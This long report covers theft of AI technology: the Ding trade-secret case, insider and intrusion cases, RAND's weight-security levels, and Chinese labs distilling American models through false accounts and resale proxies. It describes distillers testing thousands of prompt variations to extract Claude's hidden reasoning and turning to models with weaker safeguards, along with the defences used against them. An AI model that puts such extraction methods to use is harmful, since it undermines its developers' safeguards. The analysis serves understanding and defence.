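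Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to build his company in partnership with the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria would not infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The December 2023 download fit the prosecution's timeline, but the judge doubted that Ding could steal again what he already had. The judge also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

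In June the judge upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports his finding that nothing at trial suggested that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. At most, the judge found, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

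The law is broad, but the proof it demands is hard to get. Prosecutors don't have to show that a state ordered the theft, but they must show that the thief had the state in mind when taking the material. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that they usually prove this with communications, payments or a documented relationship. In Ding's case they had investor presentations praising national AI policy, which almost any Chinese founder might write, and a talent application that came too late. The ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, list that ineptitude among the things that undermined the proof of intent.

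The legal test is a poor match for the policy concern. Someone who steals to get rich and finds a state customer a year later escapes the heavier charge, although the state may gain just as much as if it had planned the theft. The acquittal also does not show that the Chinese state had no part in what Ding did. Twelve jurors had found the evidence convincing before one judge found it insufficient, partly because of how prosecutors chose to argue the case.

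### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeals

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000.

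At sentencing, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". He went above the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought did not reflect the seriousness of the offence. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, so such a low range suggests the court could establish little loss from the theft of documents that prosecutors had described as a decade of Google's work.

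Other engineers have served or faced longer terms without an espionage charge. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber, received 18 months in 2020. Gong, a California engineer who stole designs from his employer, received nearly four years. According to the Justice Department, he told Chinese talent programmes that the electronic converters he proposed to build could be used in radar and missile navigation. His purpose was far more openly military than Ding's, but his conviction was for ordinary trade-secret theft.

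On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect on 5 January 2023. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the act covers foreign persons who the president determines have knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The government makes these findings itself, without first having to convince a jury. It could therefore punish a company in China two months after a judge had found too little proof that the theft was meant to help the Chinese government. Much of what Ding copied fell outside the act, because he began uploading more than seven months before it took effect.

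The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in it and says the sanctions came without prior communication, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. No court has examined either claim. MiraclePlus is a private firm run by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, and has backed several of China's better-known AI and robotics start-ups, so the sanctions may hurt companies that had nothing to do with Ding.

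China's commerce ministry responded to the US sanctions by promising unspecified "necessary measures", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so either outcome could still change.

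### A secret that 160,000 people could read

At trial, Ding's lawyers mainly argued that Google had not taken the reasonable protective measures that trade secret law requires, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied. They also called Google's system for labelling confidential files incoherent. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) quotes Fondo's argument that "Google chose openness over security."

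The jury rejected the defence's argument, and the judge let the verdict stand. A company can take reasonable measures to protect documents and still share them widely among people who have promised to keep them confidential. But the defence had a point about the risk of sharing them so widely. If one reader in 100,000 is willing to steal, a company with 160,000 readers should expect to have one or two who are.

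Google has reason to accept some of that risk, because an engineer who can read how another team solved a problem does not have to solve it again. The National Academies panel made the same argument for open science. Laboratories have since begun to restrict internal access. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to limit which employees could see or discuss particular projects, had moved some of its technology onto computers without an internet connection, and had put fingerprint checks on some rooms. Such rules make theft harder but also slow engineers, and the companies have published no measurements of either effect.

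### What the documents are worth without the engineers

Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Ding's lawyer, Fondo, told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The jury did not have to decide whether Ding had used the documents, because taking a trade secret with the required intent is a crime even if the thief never uses it.

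Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times. Nobody has shown publicly that the platform contained Google's designs, and no product is known to have come from the stolen files. But Ding was arrested less than a year after Zhisuan was founded, so the lack of a known product is weak evidence about what an established company could have done with the same files.

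Some of the files would have been more useful than others. The cluster software can be used without a chip factory, but it was written for Google's own chips and network, so a company with chips from Nvidia or Huawei would have to rewrite much of it. The general design choices, such as how to divide work among thousands of machines and what to do when one fails, are easier to reuse.

Documents also record what a team decided more fully than what it tried and abandoned, and Ding presented himself to investors as the source of that missing knowledge. He told them he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's supercomputing technology. But he had worked on GPU software, and the files extended to chip architecture and network hardware. He most needed the documents in the areas where he had the least experience, but that inexperience also made them harder for him to use. The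 prosecutor made a similar point in her closing argument, saying he "wanted more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him".

A large Chinese chip designer could make better use of the documents. Its engineers could compare Google's choices with their own and, when deciding between two options, drop the one Google had rejected. Stolen documents of this kind are therefore most useful to a company that is already close behind, and perhaps of very little use to a start-up that hopes they will replace a team.

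### Other insiders

American AI companies also accuse each other of taking secrets through departing staff. The most litigated dispute began when Levandowski left Google in 2016. Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, sued Uber and settled in 2018 for a stake in Uber worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Justice Department, and ordered him to pay Waymo about $756,000. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

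In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers to get secrets about its Grok models, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the departing employees had done but very little that OpenAI had done. She allowed xAI to file a new complaint. Ding's case presented a similar difficulty, since there is often evidence that an employee copied files, but it usually doesn't connect the copying to the new employer, or the state, that might have wanted them.

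Using a broker further hides the link between the thief and the state. From 2022 to 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight software tools that exploit flaws nobody has yet fixed. The tools went to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The tools were not AI, but a thief could pass AI secrets to a state the same way, without ever meeting an official.

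North Korea places its own workers inside companies by having them apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or invented identities. Helpers in the United States keep the company laptops switched on. US prosecutors said in June 2025 that such workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. Their main purpose is to earn money for the North Korean government. According to the indictment, at least one overseas worker also opened files, some of them export-controlled, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors did not claim that this access had led to any AI system in North Korea.

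### Intruders

The best-known intrusion at a frontier laboratory took place early in 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker took details from those discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

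No outside investigator has publicly confirmed that belief. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied. The newspaper reported the breach more than a year after it happened, and the public would probably not have known of it otherwise. A forum is also a useful target because engineers discuss failed experiments there that formal documents leave out.

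Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent theft of AI technology for a military purpose, by a Russian espionage group that had been using the company's model Claude to run its operations. The group mainly targeted the Ukrainian government and military, but also went after companies that supply drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which interprets what the drone's camera sees. Over several days, the group worked out how the system was built and which parts and suppliers it depended on, and identified a product the maker had not yet announced.

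The link to a state is better supported in this case than in Ding's, but it is not proven. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian foreign intelligence hackers who broke into Microsoft's email. The targets fit that attribution. In July 2026, Microsoft separately described one of the group's methods, which reaches hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Anthropic is the only source for the theft of the drone software, and it did not name the victim.

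The group worked out the product's architecture and supply chain from the stolen material in a few days, without an engineer from the company to explain them. AI models are good at reading unfamiliar code, so intruders with access to one may depend less on such engineers than Ding would have in 2023. They would still lack the practical experience of building the next version.

All these cases involve documents, code or conversations. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Individuals, however, have leaked weights that companies had already shared with outsiders. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of a model that Mistral had not released.

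### Five levels of security for weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is still the usual standard for judging how well a laboratory protects its model weights. Nevo and colleagues defined each of their five security levels by the strongest attack that level should probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
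| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

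RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended that laboratories keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people who can reach them, and let staff use a model without being able to copy it. It also recommended programmes to detect insider threats and regular tests by hired attackers. According to the report, the fifth security level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

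The levels are hard to apply to the kind of material Ding took. Very few employees need a copy of the weights, so a company can restrict access to them without much difficulty, but thousands of engineers need to know how the chips and the cluster software work. A laboratory could therefore reach a high level for its weights and still lose its designs to an employee with ordinary access.

Laboratories publish little about how secure they are. When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 controls in place, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It aimed the standard at criminal groups and most other attackers, but expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company in particular. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses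 RAND's security levels directly and recommends higher ones for models that could speed up or automate AI research, but outsiders cannot tell from these recommendations which level the company has reached.

The two people who spoke to the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level. If they are right, by RAND's definitions neither company should expect to stop even a routine operation by a leading state, so good defences cannot be the main reason no such theft is publicly known. Either thefts have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, or no state has yet seriously tried, perhaps because it can get much of what it wants by hiring engineers or paying to use the model.

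## Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can buy a model's answers can copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. Developers routinely and lawfully use this method, called distillation, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when Chinese competitors use false accounts and resellers to distill their models. The companies have published large figures for how often this happens, but it is much harder to work out what the competitors gained.

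### How distillation works

A developer starts with prompts, which are tasks it wants its own model to do well, such as fixing a bug in a program. It can take them from public collections, from its own users or from the stronger model it is copying, called the teacher. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times. To filter the answers, the developer runs each corrected program to see whether it works, throws out duplicates, and may use the teacher or another model to grade the rest. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

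A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them by minimizing this loss:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t \sum_w p_T(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

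Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub><t</sub> is the answer before position *t*, *w* runs over the whole vocabulary, and *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The loss is zero when these probabilities are equal everywhere.

Companies that sell access usually show customers only the text. The developer then treats each token the teacher wrote as the right one:

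$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds about 0.11.

A developer can train a student model on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or only on the text the teacher writes. Averaged over all the answers the teacher might write, the losses for the two methods differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so the same student minimizes both. But the developer learns less from each query when only the text is visible. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "therefore" 70 percent of the time, "so" 20 percent and "hence" 10 percent. A developer who sees the probabilities learns these proportions from one query, while one who sees only text gets a single word and needs many more answers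 to estimate them. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

When the teacher only grades the student's own attempts, which is a form of reinforcement learning, the student does not imitate the teacher's text, so it can in principle outperform the teacher on tasks where attempts are easy to check.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. A teacher model asked for 17 times 24 may return only "408", and a student trained on that has to get from the question to the answer in one step. If the student also sees that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and the two add up to 408, it can learn three smaller steps and use them on other numbers. Traces for harder problems also include mistakes and the checks that caught them, which a finished answer leaves out.

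DeepSeek published a test of this method in January 2025, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained other models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, that model solved 47 percent.

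Very small sets of traces can help too. In the *s1* project, also published in early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. Its score on that competition rose from about 27 to 50 percent. The starting model had already learned a lot of mathematics from ordinary text, so training on the traces may mainly have helped it use what it already knew. Neither experiment included a student trained only on the same teacher's final answers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning steps.

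Anthropic calls transcripts of reasoning the most valuable data for a distiller, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### What American companies reported

Three American companies made public accusations in February 2026. On February 12, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning traces to combining generated data with large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. Google reported on the same day that one campaign had used more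 than 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

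In a June letter, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run the largest campaign yet. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the letter's figures. In September, Anthropic's threat report added cases from seven Chinese laboratories and much higher totals. At the end of that month, OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

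| Accused firm | Period | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Weeks to months before 23 February | Over 13 million | About 24,000 across MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Moonshot | Weeks to months before 23 February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, within the 24,000 |
| DeepSeek | Weeks to months before 23 February | Over 150,000 | Within the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
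| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Adding up the whole table would count some of Alibaba's traffic twice, because the periods in the June letter and the September report overlap by 36 days. The two totals are still compatible. The letter's figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million fell in May and early June, Alibaba would have needed about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach the report's 151 million. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Either the campaign grew a great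 deal after the letter's cut-off date, in which case the public accusation in late June did not stop it, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The June letter's 25,000 is a total for the whole campaign, while the 3,500 accounts are those in use at the peak. In September, Anthropic also described two main pools of accounts, one of nearly 5,000 and another whose size it didn't give. It said some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the 25,000 may include accounts that Alibaba shared with other customers of the same resellers.

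Counting exchanges is also a poor way to measure training data, because some of them never became examples for a student model to imitate. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude to turn them into better training examples.

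Only Anthropic and the partners it shares data with can check these attributions. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own services in some of the February cases. Chinese replies have mostly defended the technique. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who calls the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian defends distillation as common practice, as does the Fudan essay, but this does not answer the complaint about false accounts. He formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven laboratories Anthropic accused three months later.

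### The advisory's list of models

NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official claim in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's reports, but this is not necessarily independent confirmation, because the agencies may have relied partly on data from the U.S. companies.

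Several of the American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 came out too late to have been used for the original versions. The agencies list twelve models and date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly on sale by then, though "GPT-4 Mini" may be a third if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the previews of Gemini 2.5 that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August.

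"R1 and V3" most likely includes later versions released under the same names. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. That explains most of the list, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, too late to count as mid-2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

The error matters because the agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, arguing that it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3. DeepSeek could have trained V3 partly on answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and OpenAI has long suspected DeepSeek of copying its models, but answers from the nine or so later models are irrelevant to V3's cost.

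The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence permits this kind of use. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. But Anthropic wrote in its report the same month that only one distillation case had involved a model of that class, and the only firm it described targeting Fable was Zhipu, which gave up. These problems make the advisory a weak guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't show that the firms are innocent.

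Newer evidence gives some support to the agencies' finding that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, these show Chinese firms and universities using American models to build training data, and Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. Encouraging a lawful technique is different from approving of false accounts, but it makes it less plausible that officials were unaware of the practice.

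### Transfer stations and resold logs

Most of this traffic reaches American companies through proxy services called transfer stations. Uren describes a supply chain, drawing on a profile of the market by the researcher Zilan Qian. Some businesses acquire accounts in bulk, others provide foreign phone numbers or accept Chinese payments, and the stations combine what they supply. AI laboratories are a minority of the stations' customers. The others include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers, all of whom want a model they cannot legally buy.

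Access through a station can cost 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Stations use up free sign-up credits and divide one subscription among several customers. Some also charge for a top model but send the request to a cheaper one. Every prompt and answer passes through the stations' computers, and many also make money by selling these records.

A laboratory that buys these logs doesn't have to query the American model itself. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors. It says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, so Anthropic concludes that it exists to collect users' exchanges with those models.

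Logs bought this way contain real users' questions, so they can show what people want from a coding assistant better than invented prompts can. But if a station secretly substituted a cheaper model, the buyer may be paying for answers that didn't come from Claude. A buyer would need to test for this, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say the more advanced campaigns already check the quality of what they receive.

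The market also lets an American company see information that Chinese and Russian users did not mean to share with it. Anthropic says one user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, to what he thought was Moonshot's Kimi model but was actually Claude. DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Neither firm's customers appear to have known where their requests were going, so Chinese officials have their own security reason to dislike the practice.

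### From exchanges to tokens

Exchange counts sound enormous, but their significance for training depends on how much usable text they contain. A rough estimate needs three assumptions.

- **Exchanges:** 190 million, the sum of the September totals for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi. This leaves out campaigns that Anthropic missed, and purchased logs.
- **Length:** 2,000 tokens of answer and reasoning per exchange. This is a guess. A short reply may have 200 tokens and a long piece of reasoning 20,000.
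- **Survival:** one exchange in ten passes the developer's filters. This is also a guess.

On these assumptions, the five firms collected about 380 billion tokens and kept about 38 billion. If exchanges averaged 500 tokens, the raw total would be 95 billion, and if they averaged 5,000, it would be 950 billion. All of these figures are larger than the "billions" in the agencies' advisory.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text before any fine-tuning. The 380 billion tokens that five firms shared would be less than 3 percent of that, so collected answers cannot replace this first stage. But developers use far less data in the later stages, when they teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. The 19 million exchanges left after filtering would be more than twenty times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

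The cost is also modest. The list price for Claude Opus 4.6 is $25 per million output tokens, so 380 billion tokens would cost $9.5 million, or roughly $1 million to $3 million at transfer-station discounts. Long prompts would add to the bill, perhaps considerably for coding tasks, in which the customer sends whole files.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The three American agencies give the highest estimate, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six firms' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference has the same weakness as the CNAS paper's, since a firm can consider answers worth buying even if most of its progress comes from something else.

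Anthropic is slightly more cautious. In February it wrote that the accused laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company could not quantify them precisely. By September, Anthropic had its own research, in which distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the accused firms had collected. This shows that a competent developer could benefit from the data, but doesn't establish what the Chinese firms did with it.

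Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argues that the quantity of answers copied is a crude measure of their impact. Researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Learning to use a teacher's answers in training is therefore a research problem, and he expects that Chinese laboratories are doing original work on it. He also thinks that having fewer resources has probably made them slightly more efficient than Western laboratories, but he rejects the view that they are far more efficient.

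Anthropic's February figures support Lambert's point about quantity. MiniMax had made more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek had, but DeepSeek was not the weaker developer. DeepSeek may have drawn more on OpenAI's models or on bought logs, neither of which would appear in Anthropic's count. But if volume mattered most, the ranking of Chinese laboratories by ability should more closely match their ranking by how much they distilled.

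Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, forecast only a temporary setback, partly because he distinguished independent laboratories from those with data-rich parent companies. The September report makes that distinction look less useful. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign and Xiaomi ran one too, so both wanted Claude's data despite having plenty of their own. ByteDance is now the more interesting case because neither Anthropic nor the agencies have accused it. If it keeps up with the accused firms, distillation is probably not essential, although ByteDance may have avoided detection.

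Few measurements exist that could narrow the dispute. Epoch AI's results on particular tests support the claim that distillation works, but they don't support any estimate of how much of a finished Chinese model it accounts for. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distilled copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reported that he also expected distilled abilities to hold up less well over time as American companies got better at detecting the practice.

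Most plausibly, distillation saves Chinese developers a good deal of time in the later stages of training and very little in the first stage. A student model must already be strong before traces help it much, and Chinese developers build those starting models themselves. "Core" would then be too strong a word for firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, although it could be accurate for a smaller developer that starts from somebody else's open-weight model.

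The answer also affects how people judge the controls on chips. Anthropic, which has long supported those controls, argues that Chinese progress makes them look less effective than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for home-grown efficiency. It adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Even if that is right, a developer that can buy good training examples needs fewer chips to reach a given level than one that must find the solutions by trial and error, so distillation would weaken the controls without making them useless.

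### What the companies have tried

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The low prices at transfer stations suggest that this ban has done little to keep determined customers out. But it forces them to use intermediaries, which makes large campaigns easier to notice and leaves buyers unsure what they are getting.

Closing accounts has had limited success. One proxy network in the February cases ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to the other. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organization behind them so that it can close them together. It also requires proof of identity from customers who show signs of reselling or of working from an unsupported country. Sellers have already found ways past such checks, according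 to Uren, and each new requirement also burdens honest customers.

Companies also hide the model's full reasoning, which is the most valuable part of its output. Claude gives the customer a summary and returns the full version only in encrypted form. Distillers have found that published defences of this kind can be broken. Anthropic says one laboratory tried more than 12,000 variations on a request for Claude's hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts may be of little use if an attacker can make thousands of attempts and repeat the ones that work.

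Anthropic responded with a change described in its *Preserved thinking*. When a customer continues a conversation, Anthropic's system now checks that the earlier instructions, tools and messages are the ones that produced the encrypted reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other recent models. On most of the newest models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it again, so a distiller who loses an account can no longer easily move the reasoning to another. Some legitimate developers have to rewrite their software, especially if it shortens long conversations by editing earlier parts. They can discard the reasoning instead, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which they pay for.

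In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic says "early evidence" suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract, which Anthropic says is 10 to 100 times lower than before.

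Besides restricting the reuse of reasoning, Anthropic uses two filters in sequence to detect attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company sometimes closes accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive.

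The figures are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has audited them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who passes for an ordinary customer would make the defence look more effective than it was. The measure also leaves out final answers, which still have some value for training. And a tenfold cut may not be enough. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a 90 percent cut would reduce the 190 million in the September report to 19 million, and a 99 percent cut would leave 1.9 million, still more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed to train R1's students.

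Distillers blocked by one model's safeguards can also switch to another company's model and still build one with dangerous skills. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, then gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations, according to The Tribune.

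That is the best argument for companies to share what they know. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies recommend comparing activity across all of them. No published study measures the effect of this sharing separately from that of the other defences.

These defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. It says its filters block less than 0.1 percent of innocent requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million. The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. An innocent customer who came under suspicion would then get worse answers and, unlike a blocked customer, wouldn't know that anything was wrong. They might put a faulty program into use as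 a result.

### What the US government has tried

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued Kratsios's memorandum, NSTM-4. According to ASIS International, it commits the government to share information about foreign campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate. The government would also work with companies on best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed, noting that on this last point the government had promised only to consider measures. The campaign described in Anthropic's June letter had started the day before the memorandum came out and, if the company's figures are right, continued on a much larger scale.

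In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to take a stronger measure by adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The same month, it briefly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models.

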